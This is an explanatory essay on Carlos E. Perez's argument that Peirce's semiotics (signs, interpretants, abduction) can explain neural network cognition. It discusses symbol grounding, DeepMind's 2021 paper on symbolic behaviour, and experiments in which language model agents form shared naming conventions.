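# Carlos E. Perez on Peirce's Semiotics as a Framework for AI Cognition

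## Peirce's account of signs and inference, and Perez's starting point

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was an American logician, philosopher and working scientist who founded pragmatism and spent much of his life on semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to mean something. Carlos E. Perez, a software developer who writes as Intuition Machine, has argued since about 2018 that Peirce's theory helps explain what neural networks do and what general intelligence would require. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, and deep learning is the branch of AI that builds such networks in many layers. Perez came to Peirce from the idea that deep learning is a kind of intuition, which fits less easily with Peirce's theory than one might expect.

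Perez is a software architect. According to the notes to Jim Rutt's podcast episode *EP 187 Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI* (2023), he has 30 years in the business, a master's degree in computer science from the University of Massachusetts, and US patents in expert systems and social networks. His books include *Artificial Intuition*, *Deep Learning AI Playbook*, *Artificial Empathy* and a guide to writing prompts for GPT-4, and he publishes essays on Medium and long threads on X. According to the same notes, his books on intuition, fluency and empathy focus on applying semiotic methods to deep learning. That description seems to have been applied to the first book in hindsight. *Artificial Intuition* (2017) has a chapter on conversation, with a section on learning to communicate, but no heading in its table of contents mentions signs or Peirce.

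### Deep learning as intuition

Perez argued for artificial intuition in an essay that KDnuggets ran in February 2017 as *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability.) He starts from dual process theory, the view in psychology that people have two kinds of cognition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. Fabrizio Falchi, of the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR, describes System 1 as fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2 as slow, effortful and logical. Perez associates classical AI, with its explicit rules, with logic and deep learning with intuition. He says researchers arrived at this by accident.

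Much of the argument comes from Monica Anderson, a researcher who Perez says saw early that reductionist methods could not produce intuition. She meant methods that require the best possible answer, all the answers, or the same answer every time, reached by steps that a person can inspect. She proposed building instead from parts with no intelligence of their own, such as trial and error, table lookup and mindless copying, because a designer who starts with intelligent parts still has to explain their intelligence. Perez accepts this, but for him the important requirement is that each part act only on local knowledge. He concedes that deep learning falls short of this standard, because its usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, needs global knowledge, which it passes back to the parts. He also thought the field might still lack basic mechanisms, including one that would let a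 system apply what it had learned from one task to another.

The comparison with intuition was reasonable at the time, and Kahneman made it too. Fortune (2017) reported his remark that AI "seems to be mimicking intuitive skills in System 1". He had in mind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a Go champion the year before. AlphaGo was the most celebrated case of machine intuition, but it also used a good deal of explicit search. As Falchi points out, it combined deep learning with Monte Carlo tree search, a classical technique that tries out lines of play.

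A bigger difficulty is that the essay has no account of meaning. Perez describes how quick judgment could come out of simple parts, but he does not ask what a network's internal states are about, or how a word differs from any other pattern a network might learn to recognise. Dual process theory could hardly have helped him, since it sorts thinking by speed and effort. People understand a sentence in their own language about as quickly as they recognise a face, but only the sentence depends on conventions that a community shares.

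Perez made room for language in a later essay, which divided intelligence into three dimensions. As the psychologist Howard Gardner describes it in *Comment on "Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress"*, the scheme places adaptive learning of the sort found in organisms under an "autonomous" dimension, decision making under "computation", and language, conventions and culture under "social". Gardner would have put language with computation, and he suspected that the scheme might confuse what a system is trying to accomplish with how it does so. The idea that Peirce would fill a gap here is an inference from the order of Perez's writings; Perez does not say this himself.

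### Sign, object and interpretant

An essay in the collection *A Perfusion of Signs* uses Peirce's definition of a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The object is what the sign stands for, and the interpretant is the effect the sign produces, typically a thought that is itself a further sign of the same object.

When smoke rises above a wood, the smoke is the sign, the fire is the object, and the interpretant is the thought that something is burning there. Fire causes smoke whether or not anyone is looking, but this two-term relation doesn't make the smoke *mean* fire. The smoke becomes a sign when somebody connects it with a fire, and different people can do this differently. A walker may think of danger, while a charcoal burner may think that his kiln has caught fire. The smoke and the fire are the same in both cases, so an account of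 only those two would leave out the difference between the interpretants.

Only some features of a sign, such as smoke, matter to how it signifies its object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, a molehill signifies a mole because moles make molehills. The molehill's colour depends on the soil and has little to do with this. The object also limits what can serve as a sign of it. A sign of the mole on the lawn has to show that a mole is physically there, as either a molehill or droppings would.

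An interpretant can itself be a sign, and so have an interpretant of its own. For example, the thought that something is burning may lead to the thought that the wind is blowing this way, which may lead to a telephone call. Peirce called this process semiosis. He also counted feelings and efforts as interpretants, such as the feeling a piece of music produces and the effort of a soldier obeying the command to ground arms. The scope of the term is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* treats the interpretant as always having a mental element, while the essay in *A Perfusion of Signs* gives it both a conscious side and a bodily one that an observer could in principle detect. Machines have many observable internal events, so anyone looking for interpretants in them will want to know whether such events are enough without consciousness.

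In the 1860s Peirce defined "intuition" as "a cognition not determined by a previous cognition of the same object", and he denied that people have any. Perez's artificial intuition is fast judgment learned from experience, so it depends on earlier cases and Peirce's denial does not refute it. The denial does call into question the contrast between intuition and logic in the 2017 essay. Semioticon's *The Philosophic Significance of Signification* (2023) also uses the smoke example. For Peirce, to see smoke as a sign of fire is already to infer that a fire exists. Inference in this sense does not depend on speed, so a judgment that Kahneman would assign to System 1 can still be an inference, and a student of Peirce would want to know which kind.

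### Icons, indices and symbols

Peirce classified signs in several ways, and the division he used most is based on how a sign relates to its object. An icon refers by resemblance, as a portrait does. An index refers by a real connection, as a weathercock does to the wind that turns it. A symbol refers by convention or rule. The word "man" does not resemble men and is not causally tied to any particular man, but English speakers understand it because they share a habit of taking it to mean men.

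Most signs are mixtures. A bookshop's sign is an index of the shop because it hangs there, an icon if it has a picture of a book, and a symbol if it also has the word "book". By 1903 Peirce doubted that anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index. So the three terms work better as names for aspects of a sign than as separate categories, and a photograph can be both an icon and an index.

The division is based on three categories that Peirce applied to nearly everything. Firstness is quality or feeling in itself, like music that a listener enjoys without reflecting on it. Secondness is brute fact, where one thing meets another, like a knock on the door that interrupts the music. Thirdness is law, habit and relation, like Kepler's laws, which connect separate observations of Mars. An icon depends on a quality, an index on a fact and a symbol on a rule.

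### Three kinds of inference

Logicians before Peirce generally recognised two kinds of argument, deductive and inductive. Peirce added a third, inference that proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, a magazine article of August 1878, he called it "hypothesis" and used a bag of beans as his example. He later named it abduction.

He works with three statements. The rule is that all the beans from this bag are white. The case is that these beans are from this bag. The result is that these beans are white. Any two of them can serve as premises for the third:

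| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result: these beans are white |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule: all the beans from this bag are white |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case: these beans are from this bag |

Only the deduction is certain. In the induction, somebody draws a handful of beans from the bag, finds them all white and generalises to the rest, which may include a black one. For the abduction, Peirce imagines walking into a room with several bags of different beans and a handful of white ones on the table. He searches, finds one bag that holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from there, though it may not have. He thought hypothesis in general "a weak kind of argument" that often leaves us only surmising.

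Its attraction is that it reaches further than induction. In the 1878 text, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Peirce describes measuring the volume of water at various temperatures and fitting a formula to the measurements:

v = 1 + at + bt² + ct³

Here v is the relative volume and t the temperature. Once the form of the equation is settled, finding the values of a, b and c is arithmetic. Even if the formula predicts new measurements very well, it is still an induction, because the inference is only that more of the same will follow. The kinetic theory of gases, by contrast, explains why a gas under twice the pressure shrinks to about half its volume by supposing that the gas consists of tiny particles striking the walls of the container. Peirce counted this as hypothesis because the particles, which no one had observed, are different in kind from anything in the data.

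Peirce's bean example does not show very well how abduction can introduce a new idea, because the man in the room already has the bags and the rule in front of him and only has to match one to the other. Ben (2016), a contributor to an email discussion of Peirce, observed that many of Peirce's examples are like this, merely extending a known rule to a surprising case. The same exchange includes a 1903 passage in which Peirce says abduction can also suggest "a new conception". The dispute over machine abduction depends a good deal on whether a critic means choosing among existing explanations or coming up with a new one.

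Peirce grew dissatisfied with using the syllogism to explain abduction. In *MS 475-476 (1903)*, the manuscript of a lecture at the Lowell Institute in Boston, he recalled that he had first thought of abduction as the inference of a minor premise from the major premise and the conclusion, as in the bean argument. He had come to think that this formal definition conveyed little to anyone who had not studied syllogisms deeply, and he dropped it from his introductory presentation. He also admitted that he had confused abduction with induction in one of his papers on induction.

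Peirce replaced it with an account of abduction as a stage of inquiry. Corfield (2025), in *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, quotes a text of 1901 in which Peirce calls abduction "merely preparatory" and the first step of scientific reasoning, with induction as the last. An investigator meets a surprising fact and proposes a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. They then deduce what else ought to be true if the hypothesis is, and use induction, which in this later scheme covers all testing, to find out whether the hypothesis is true. If the test fails, the investigator looks for another hypothesis. The 1878 article had already required a reasoner to pose the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that would test it, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds. But an abduction now had to supply a hypothesis worth testing and no longer had to be convincing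 by itself.

### The symbol grounding problem

Perez's 2017 essay passed over what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to be about things outside it. Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Computers seem to be in the same position. A program can take the string "smoke", find a rule that pairs it with "fire", and print "fire". It would run just as well on two nonsense words, and it appears that only the people who read its output connect it with actual fires. Harnad proposed tying a base layer of symbols to perception and building the rest on top. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning which sensory patterns go with which names.

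Peirce's early theory contains a similar chain. If every sign needs an interpretant and every interpretant is a sign, there can be no last sign. In the 1860s he accepted this calmly, and scholars disagree about whether he ever gave it up. But his later work gives the chain some connection to things other than words. In the 1880s he and his student Oscar Mitchell developed the logic of "all" and "some", which needed variables for individual things that no description could single out. Peirce treated these variables as indices, signs that connect directly with particular things. He had earlier regarded icons and indices as secondary, but logic now required indices. Around 1906 he added that the final interpretant of an intellectual concept is a habit of acting, which the verbal definition only expresses. On that view, a person who understands "fire" can do more than define it, because they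 have encountered particular fires and have a settled readiness to act in certain ways when they meet another.

None of this solves the problem for a machine, but it makes the problem more specific, because one can ask which of a system's signs have a real connection with their objects and what habits those signs produce. A network that learns from photographs has a causal link to the things photographed, while one that learns only from text has at best an indirect link, through the people who wrote the text. Whether an indirect link is enough was still an open question when Perez argued, in August 2020, that neural networks work on signs.

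## Perez's 2020 case that neural networks work on signs

In August 2020 Perez turned from intuition to signs. On the 29th he posted the opening of his essay "Peirce's Semiotics and General Intelligence" as a thread on X. He begins by complaining that deep learning produces results without a theory to explain them. Two older research programmes did have theories. Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, studied how animals and machines control themselves through feedback. Logic-based AI studied how a program can reason by manipulating symbols according to rules. Perez thinks each explains half of cognition, and that a full account must join them by grounding the symbols. He proposes that Peirce's semiotics can do this, with refinements from the physicist David Bohm and the architect Christopher Alexander.

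A thermostat and a theorem prover illustrate the two halves. The thermostat is in constant contact with the room it heats but cannot represent any other room. The theorem prover can reason about any room described to it, and its proofs would be the same whatever happened to an actual room. Peirce's theory is attractive here because it covers both cases. The bend of the thermostat's metal strip is an index of the temperature, the sentence "the room is cold" consists of symbols, and both are signs that can have interpretants.

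But a common vocabulary does not join the halves by itself. Peirce explains what an index and a symbol have in common, but building a machine also requires knowing how it could get from one to the other. Bohm held that reality is an undivided movement from which people abstract separate things, and Alexander held that the parts of a good building get their character from the whole. Both put relations before things, which is presumably why Perez uses them, but this doesn't explain how a machine could get from an index to a symbol either.

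The argument also has an earlier gap, because deep learning could lack a theory without the missing theory being about meaning. A proof that the usual training method tends to find solutions that work on new data would be a theory of deep learning, and it would apply equally to networks that translate Greek and networks that predict copper prices. Perez needs a separate reason to think that networks work on signs, and he offered one the following month.

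### Peirce as a forerunner

Perez supports his choice of Peirce with some history. He credits Peirce with universal logic gates, says Peirce published little, and suggests he influenced the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

The claim about logic gates is essentially right. A logic gate turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and a gate is universal if copies of it are enough to build all the others. NAND, which gives "false" only when both inputs are true, is universal:

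NOT a = a NAND a

a AND b = (a NAND b) NAND (a NAND b)

a OR b = (a NAND a) NAND (b NAND b)

Peirce found about 1880 that a single operation could do all this, and that NOR ("neither") would also work. According to *Re* (2021), a blog post on Peirce's logic, he did not publish the result, and it was later named after Henry Sheffer, who published a proof in 1913. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Peirce 40 years ahead of Sheffer, though these dates are 33 years apart. In 1880 Peirce had only a logical operation, but in an 1886 letter he described how electrical switches could carry out logic. Warren McCulloch, who published a mathematical model of neural networks with Walter Pitts in 1943, later mentioned Peirce's discovery, so at least one founder of the field knew of it. Still, the discovery belongs to the logical half of Perez's division, because a NAND gate works the same way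 whatever its inputs represent.

Peirce published about 12,000 printed pages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so it is misleading to say that he published little. Still, most of what he wrote stayed in manuscript, about 80,000 handwritten pages. Readers had trouble with the published work too, because it was scattered, and the editors of the *Collected Papers*, which began to appear in the 1930s, often combined passages from different periods of his life.

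The evidence that Heisenberg owed a debt to Peirce is weaker. Peirce did argue that chance is a real feature of nature, and an EBSCO reference article on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle names him as an earlier critic of determinism. *Charles Peirce and Quantum Mechanics* (Hartshorne, 1973) credits Peirce and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with suggesting that nature's basic regularities might be irreducibly statistical. Hartshorne had edited Peirce's papers and talked with Heisenberg, so he was well placed to notice a debt, but he describes Peirce as anticipating quantum mechanics, not influencing it. He also thinks Peirce missed the other basic idea of quantum mechanics, discontinuity, and argued enthusiastically for continuity instead. Peirce had published his case against determinism in 1892, so Heisenberg could have read it, but that does not show that he did.

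### Meaning-making as the discovery of rewrite rules

In a September 2020 thread, Perez describes meaning-making as the discovery of rewrite rules for signs. A rewrite rule replaces one representation with another. In algebra, for example, the rule x + 0 → x replaces "7 + 0" with "7". One can describe a running program as a series of such replacements, and Perez describes the layers of a neural network in the same way.

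The word "discovery" is important because a neural network's rules come out of training, whereas a programmer writes the rules of an algebra program. This suggests how the two halves of cognition might work together. Training corrects the network through feedback, as in cybernetics, and the trained network then applies what it learned to new inputs, somewhat as a logic program applies its rules.

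Perez also discusses initialisation, the choice of a network's weights before training. If all the weights start equal, the units in a layer never learn to do different things. A small network shows why. One input, x = 1, goes to two hidden units, and each multiplies it by its own incoming weight. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by its own outgoing weight. All four weights start at 0.5, and the target is 1.

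Each hidden unit: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Output: y = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Error: E = ½(y − 1)² = 0.125

Training moves each weight against its slope, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The slope of the error with respect to the output is y − 1 = −0.5. For an outgoing weight, one multiplies this by the value of the hidden unit, 0.5. For an incoming weight, one multiplies it by the outgoing weight, 0.5, and the input, 1. The result is −0.25 in every case, so with a learning rate of 0.1 every weight moves to

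0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.525

The output rises to about 0.551, so the network has learned something. But the two hidden units are still copies of each other, and their slopes will be equal at every later step. If the incoming weights start at 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the outgoing weights move to 0.52 and 0.53, and the units begin to diverge. This doesn't help here, because two linear units with one input can't compute anything that a single one can't. In a larger network with nonlinear units, it lets one unit respond to edges and another to colours. Engineers therefore usually start with small random weights.

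Perez gets one detail wrong when he treats a block of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, as a rule that rewrites tokens into tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in a model's fixed vocabulary. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before the first block. Every block maps vectors to vectors, and the model converts a vector into scores for the possible next tokens only after the last block. The model as a whole does rewrite tokens, since it takes a sequence of them and adds one. But the vectors inside it don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and a block typically adds something to a vector, whereas an algebraic rule would replace one expression with another. "Rewrite rule" is therefore a loose description of a block, which matters if the block is supposed to be working on signs.

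### The missing object

A rewrite rule relates two terms, an input and an output, but Peirce's sign relates three. If the input is the sign and the output is its interpretant, Perez still has to say what the object is.

Peirce thought that three-term relations differed in kind from two-term ones. For example, "Anna gives Ben a book" means more than that Anna put the book down and Ben picked it up. According to his reduction thesis, no combination of one-term and two-term relations can produce a genuine three-term relation. The logician W. V. O. Quine later published a proof that two-term relations are enough to construct all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both men as correct, because Quine allowed more ways of combining relations than Peirce did. An exact proof of Peirce's version came only in 1988.

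The thesis bears on Perez's proposal because combining layers still gives a relation between two terms. If one rule takes a to b and another takes b to c, together they take a to c. Adding layers makes the rule more complicated but doesn't bring in an object. A defender of Perez might reply that the rule itself is the third term, since Peirce counted laws as Thirdness, but the rule connecting "smoke" with "fire" isn't the object that "smoke" stands for.

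A better answer, suggested by the small network, is that the object is the state of affairs that determines the targets. Suppose the network's input is 1 when there is smoke and its target is 1 when there is a fire. The arithmetic would be the same if the numbers recorded clouds and rain, so nothing in the calculation makes it about fire. During training, however, actual fires determine the targets, which in turn change the weights. The trained weights would then be something like a habit that fires have produced. This is probably the most Peircean version of Perez's claim. It suits a network that learns from labelled photographs better than a language model, whose target during its main training is the next token in a text.

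The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Peirce's general representing relation from the sign relation proper, in which the interpretant is mental. A network could therefore represent things without having a mind. But even in the general relation, the interpretant has to represent the same object as the sign did. One layer affects the next, but Perez would also have to show that the second layer's vector is still about the fire.

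### Model responses as interpretants

Later writers have found the missing terms by looking outside the network. In *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025) treat a user's prompt to a language model as the sign. The object is the user's intention and the things in the world that the prompt concerns, and the interpretant is the model's processing and response. The response becomes a new sign for the user, who may write another prompt, so the conversation forms a chain of semiosis. They attribute the model's interpretation to statistical pattern matching, not conscious understanding, but they don't think this excludes it from semiosis.

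Thellefsen and colleagues' account has all three terms, but it depends heavily on the user. In their model, communication succeeds when the two sides share a universe of discourse, have relevant background experience, and reach a shared understanding, which the user's evaluation of the response reveals. But a user who asks for the population of Denmark may be satisfied with a false figure. Peirce distinguished the object as a sign presents it from the object as it is independently of the sign, and here the population presented differs from the actual one. Thellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that models can state falsehoods with authority, and they advise users to verify factual answers, so the connection between the answer and the actual population depends partly on the user's checking. They also analyze conversations, which doesn't support the claim that individual layers work on signs.

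Martin Thellefsen also co-wrote a less favourable account in *The Peircean Theory of AI* (Friedman and Thellefsen, 2025). The article defines interpretants by function, so a recommendation system's changing predictions count as interpretants even though the system doesn't understand anyone's preferences. It describes a loop in which a conversational system gives a provisional answer, checks it against feedback and the conversation so far, and refines it. Yet Friedman and Thellefsen call the result "a simulacrum of genuine semiosis", because the machine doesn't truly reflect on its methods or consciously make meaning.

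It is hard to hold both that an interpretant is whatever plays a certain role and that it requires consciousness, because the first view gives no reason to rule out a machine that plays the role without being conscious. If consciousness is necessary, the functional definition describes something other than an interpretant. Reflection on methods is a more useful test, because one can observe whether a system notices that its way of working has failed and tries another. Friedman and Thellefsen illustrate their loop with an example but report no experiment, so their conclusion that interpretation is lacking rests mainly on the definition. They also recall that Peirce discussed logical machines in 1887 and thought that such a machine could not find its own problems or go beyond the operations built into it, limits that don't depend on consciousness either.

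The article also describes a project closer to Perez's. The computer scientist Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii looked for Peirce's three categories in combinator calculus, a minimal programming language that runs entirely on rewrite rules. One rule, K x y → x, keeps the first of two items and drops the second. According to Friedman and Thellefsen, the difficult part was Thirdness, which she connected with self-reference and which can lead a program into an infinite regress. Self-reference would make a program about itself, but it would not connect the program with anything outside it, such as a fire.

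*Sign machines* suggests that the question of whether machines take part in semiosis may not have a yes-or-no answer. It starts from synechism, Peirce's doctrine that things are continuous with one another, and rejects a strict division between intelligent thought and mechanical processes. On this view, a machine might take part in semiosis to some degree. Anyone who holds this view would still have to say what varies by degree, and the connection with an object is an obvious candidate.

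### Embeddings as indices

Perez's case requires signs inside the network, and Levin (2026), in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science*, looks for them in embeddings, the vectors that represent words. A model places "king" close to "queen" and "throne" because of how these words occur in its training text, and nobody assigned the position by convention. Peirce required an index to be really affected by its object, so Levin concludes that the vector is an index. The idea came from Leif Weatherby and Brian Justie, who wrote of "indexical AI" in 2022. Levin concedes that the causation is statistical, unlike the wind pushing a weathercock, but considers it enough that a real process determines the position.

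Levin's own contribution is mathematical. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 measures how closely their directions match. For random vectors in n dimensions, it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/n. In three dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.58, so strong alignments often arise by chance. In the 768 dimensions of the language model BERT it is about 0.036, so a dot product of 0.2 would be more than five standard deviations from zero. Trained embeddings are not random, so this is only a baseline, but it helps explain how a slight alignment between two words' vectors can carry information.

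The weak point is again the object. Like anything a network learns from text alone, the vector for "king" has only an indirect link with kings. It is a good index of how people use the word, but calling it an index of kings requires a further argument. Levin skips that argument by treating the structure of linguistic practice as the meaning of "king". Perez's point about initialisation raises another difficulty. Two training runs that start from different random weights will generally give "king" different coordinates, even if its relations to "queen" and "throne" come out much the same. The text therefore determines a pattern of relations among the vectors, and a single vector indicates very little on its own. This is still the best support for Perez among these papers, because it identifies something inside a network that has a real connection to something outside it, though it leaves open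 what the interpretant would be.

### From Peirce's nouns to Bohm's verbs

In an October 2020 thread, Perez says that Peirce's vocabulary has hardened and that he prefers the Rheomode, Bohm's experiment with a language based on verbs. Bohm took the name from the Greek for "flow" and set out the idea in *Wholeness and the Implicate Order* (1980). He thought that sentences with a subject, a verb and an object encourage people to divide the world into separate things. "It is raining", for instance, seems to require an "it" that does the raining. In the Rheomode, the verb is primary and other words derive from it. "To levate" is to lift something into attention, and "to re-levate" is to lift it again in a particular context. The act is "re-levant" if it fits that context.

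Perez has a point about the vocabulary. Peirce's three main classifications of signs allow 27 combinations, of which he thought 10 were possible, and it is easy to apply the labels without learning anything. Thellefsen and colleagues classify a request for a eulogy for a fictional robot as a legisign because it follows a conventional form, a sinsign because somebody entered it at a particular moment, and a qualisign because of its emotional tone. Almost any prompt would fit all three labels. Friedman and Thellefsen call a system's provisional answer iconic and its refined answer symbolic, although both consist of words. Even "sign" and "interpretant" sound like different sorts of thing, but the same response can be an interpretant of the prompt and a sign to the user.

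Verbs would help with that, since they describe what something is doing at the time. But Peirce already had a word for the process, semiosis, and his noun "object" names what a sign refers to, which Bohm's verbs don't. A language model can write "the building is on fire" in a short story or in a message to the fire brigade. The sentence may be relevant in both places, but the message is a false alarm unless there is a fire.

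## DeepMind's 2021 paper on symbols and Perez's reading of it

In February 2021, four months after Perez's Rheomode thread, DeepMind researchers published a theory of symbols that draws on Peirce. Perez discussed it in two threads that month. He compared the theory's criteria with what deep learning could do and suggested that the researchers might have drawn on a post he wrote in 2018.

### Symbols as conventions among users

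Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of classical AI, thought that manipulating symbols by rule was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro and colleagues (2021) start with symbol users instead. They define a symbol as something that gets its meaning from a convention, and say it is a symbol only for those who "demonstrably and actively participate" in that convention.

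Someone presses 7 × 8 on a pocket calculator and reads 56. Newell and Simon would say that the calculator has manipulated symbols. Santoro and colleagues would say that "56" is a symbol for the person, who can use it to order chairs or dispute the answer with a colleague, but not for the calculator.

The paper takes from Peirce the idea that symbols, unlike icons and indices, refer by convention. It also requires a symbol to have a user, which fits his definition of a sign as something that stands to somebody for something. The word "demonstrably" makes symbol use a matter of observable behaviour, so one can ask whether a machine uses symbols without first deciding whether it is conscious, which was the difficulty in Friedman and Thellefsen's account. But convention alone does not connect a symbol with its object, and Perez's 2020 case had the same gap.

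In 2020, Perez looked for signs in the network's layers. No community has a convention about the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, so they are not symbols under DeepMind's definition. They could still be indices, as Levin argues. The paper therefore supports Perez's choice of Peirce more than it supports his description of the layers.

Santoro and colleagues conclude that if symbols depend on taking part in conventions, researchers should study that behaviour and worry less about building in a particular mechanism for handling symbols. They suggest that AI systems could develop whatever machinery the behaviour needs through social and cultural interaction. A system that learned this way might come to treat something as a symbol on its own account. How much participation such learning requires is an open question. A language model trains on an enormous record of people using conventions,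 but during that training nobody answers it, corrects its usage or adopts a word it has coined.

### The seven criteria

The 2021 version of the paper lists seven traits of symbolic behaviour: receptive, constructive, embedded, malleable, separable, meaningful and graded. American restaurant slang can illustrate most of them. A cook who calls out "eighty-six the salmon" means that the kitchen has run out of salmon.

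Receptive behaviour means adopting a convention that other people already have. A new waiter hears the call a few times and stops offering salmon. Perez held that most deep learning was receptive, which is true if training counts. An image classifier learns from thousands of labelled photographs what English speakers call a cat. Once training ends, it can't learn a new label by being told it, as the waiter can. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. That is much closer to what the waiter does, and few networks could do it in early 2021.

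Constructive behaviour means making a new convention, as when the staff invent a word for customers who arrive five minutes before closing. Perez thought deep learning lacked this ability. This claim is the most testable of his comments, and later experiments are directly relevant to it.

An agent whose symbol use is malleable can change conventions or adapt when they change. For example, "eighty-six" came to mean throwing out a drunk customer as well as running out of a dish. Symbol use is embedded when the user treats a symbol as part of a wider system of symbols. The cook's call would be useless to someone who didn't know the menu. Language models arguably have this trait, since they learn each word from its relations to others and, for example, represent "king" near "queen".

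Meaningful behaviour requires understanding what the symbols are about. A waiter who understands why the cook called out will suggest the trout, while one who has only learned to avoid the word "salmon" may leave the customer with nothing to order. This criterion is the closest to the symbol grounding problem and is harder to test than the others. A waiter could have learned by rote to suggest the trout, so an observer would have to test him in situations nobody had prepared him for.

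Perez did not know what to make of "graded", which means that symbolic ability comes in degrees, so that a waiter in his first week has some of it and the head waiter has more. His puzzlement is understandable, because the other items on the list are abilities, while "graded" describes how an agent can have them. It still matters for Perez's own verdicts, because "receptive" and "absent" are yes-or-no answers to a question the authors consider a matter of degree.

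In the revision of January 2022, Santoro and colleagues dropped "separable" and kept the other six.

### Perez's claim of priority

Perez's suggestion that the authors may have drawn on his 2018 post rests on similarity. Both used Peirce to think about neural networks, and Perez did so first. The reference list of the revised paper does not include him, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, since researchers often read blog posts they never cite. However, the idea that symbols refer by convention is in any introduction to Peirce, so anyone who has read one will know it. To show influence, Perez would need to point to something distinctive that is in both his post and the paper but not in their common sources.

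The DeepMind authors could have reached the same ideas by other routes. One of them, Andrew Lampinen, has a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Stanford, according to Imbue's *Andrew Lampinen, DeepMind* (2022), and cognitive scientists had argued about symbols and neural networks for decades. In AI, Goertzel (1999), in *Wild Computing*, had already connected symbol grounding with semiotics. He wanted a program asked for "big novels" to check file sizes and find novels that were actually big, rather than texts containing that phrase. A system that grounds its own symbols, he wrote, "makes its own meanings". The DeepMind authors also wanted machines to have symbols of their own, but a program can connect "big" with file size by itself, while a convention needs at least two parties.

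Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, used Peirce in more technical detail two years before the DeepMind paper. They cite his *Collected Papers* and do not cite Perez. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, and in particular a proposal that such a program could express all its knowledge of the world as predictions. The basic unit of the proposal is the general value function. It estimates the expected total of some future signal C, with each later value discounted by factors γ between 0 and 1:

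G = C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …

One of their examples is how long a robot will take to bump into a wall if it keeps walking forwards. Suppose C is 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until the bump and 0 from then on. If the robot bumps into the wall on its third step, G = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of steps.

The robot can learn to predict this number by comparing successive estimates. Say it expects five more steps, takes one, and now expects three. The error in its earlier estimate is

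δ = C + γ × (new estimate) − (old estimate) = 1 + 1 × 3 − 5 = −1

The earlier estimate was apparently one step too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot lowers it from 5 to 4.9, and over many walks the estimates approach the real distances.

Kearney and Oxton match this process with Peirce's three categories, which they rename Sensation, Perception and Generality. The robot's raw sensor reading is Sensation. The estimate is Perception, since it relates what the robot senses to its actions and to the signal it is predicting. They find nothing that corresponds to Generality, the application of a general idea to a particular case. The estimate blends all the robot's experience into one number, so the robot cannot tell that the wall it has just hit is the same wall it hit ten and a hundred steps ago. They conclude that predictions alone do not make meaning, although a model that related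 many predictions to one another might.

The argument is conceptual. The authors report no experiment and do not show that the richer model would recognise the wall. Their argument is still more exact than Perez's account of rewrite rules, because it identifies something specific that the system cannot do. They also anticipate the response that predictions already count as meaningful under a looser theory of signs, and point out that adopting such a theory would not make the robot any better at recognising walls.

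### Conventions among language model agents

Perez's claim that deep learning lacked the constructive ability was too strong even in 2021 if he meant to include systems built for that purpose. In 1995, Luc Steels had described artificial agents that developed a shared vocabulary. In 2016, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to signal to the other which of two pictures was the target. The claim is easier to defend for general-purpose networks, which nobody had trained to do this.

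Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested general-purpose language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in May 2025. In most of their runs, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. At each step the experimenters picked two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five games, including its partners' choices. The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own points but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

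At first the agents seldom matched. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent was choosing it. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a shared convention by the fifteenth population-wide round, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and when choosing from a list of 26 letters.

The choice of letter was not random. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. They chose M 48.7% of the time on their second turn and 56.3% on their third, and the population went on to favour M. This happened because of how the agents responded to their histories. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but with Q and M exchanged chose Q only 45.1% of the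 time. Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that tests of its members in isolation would miss.

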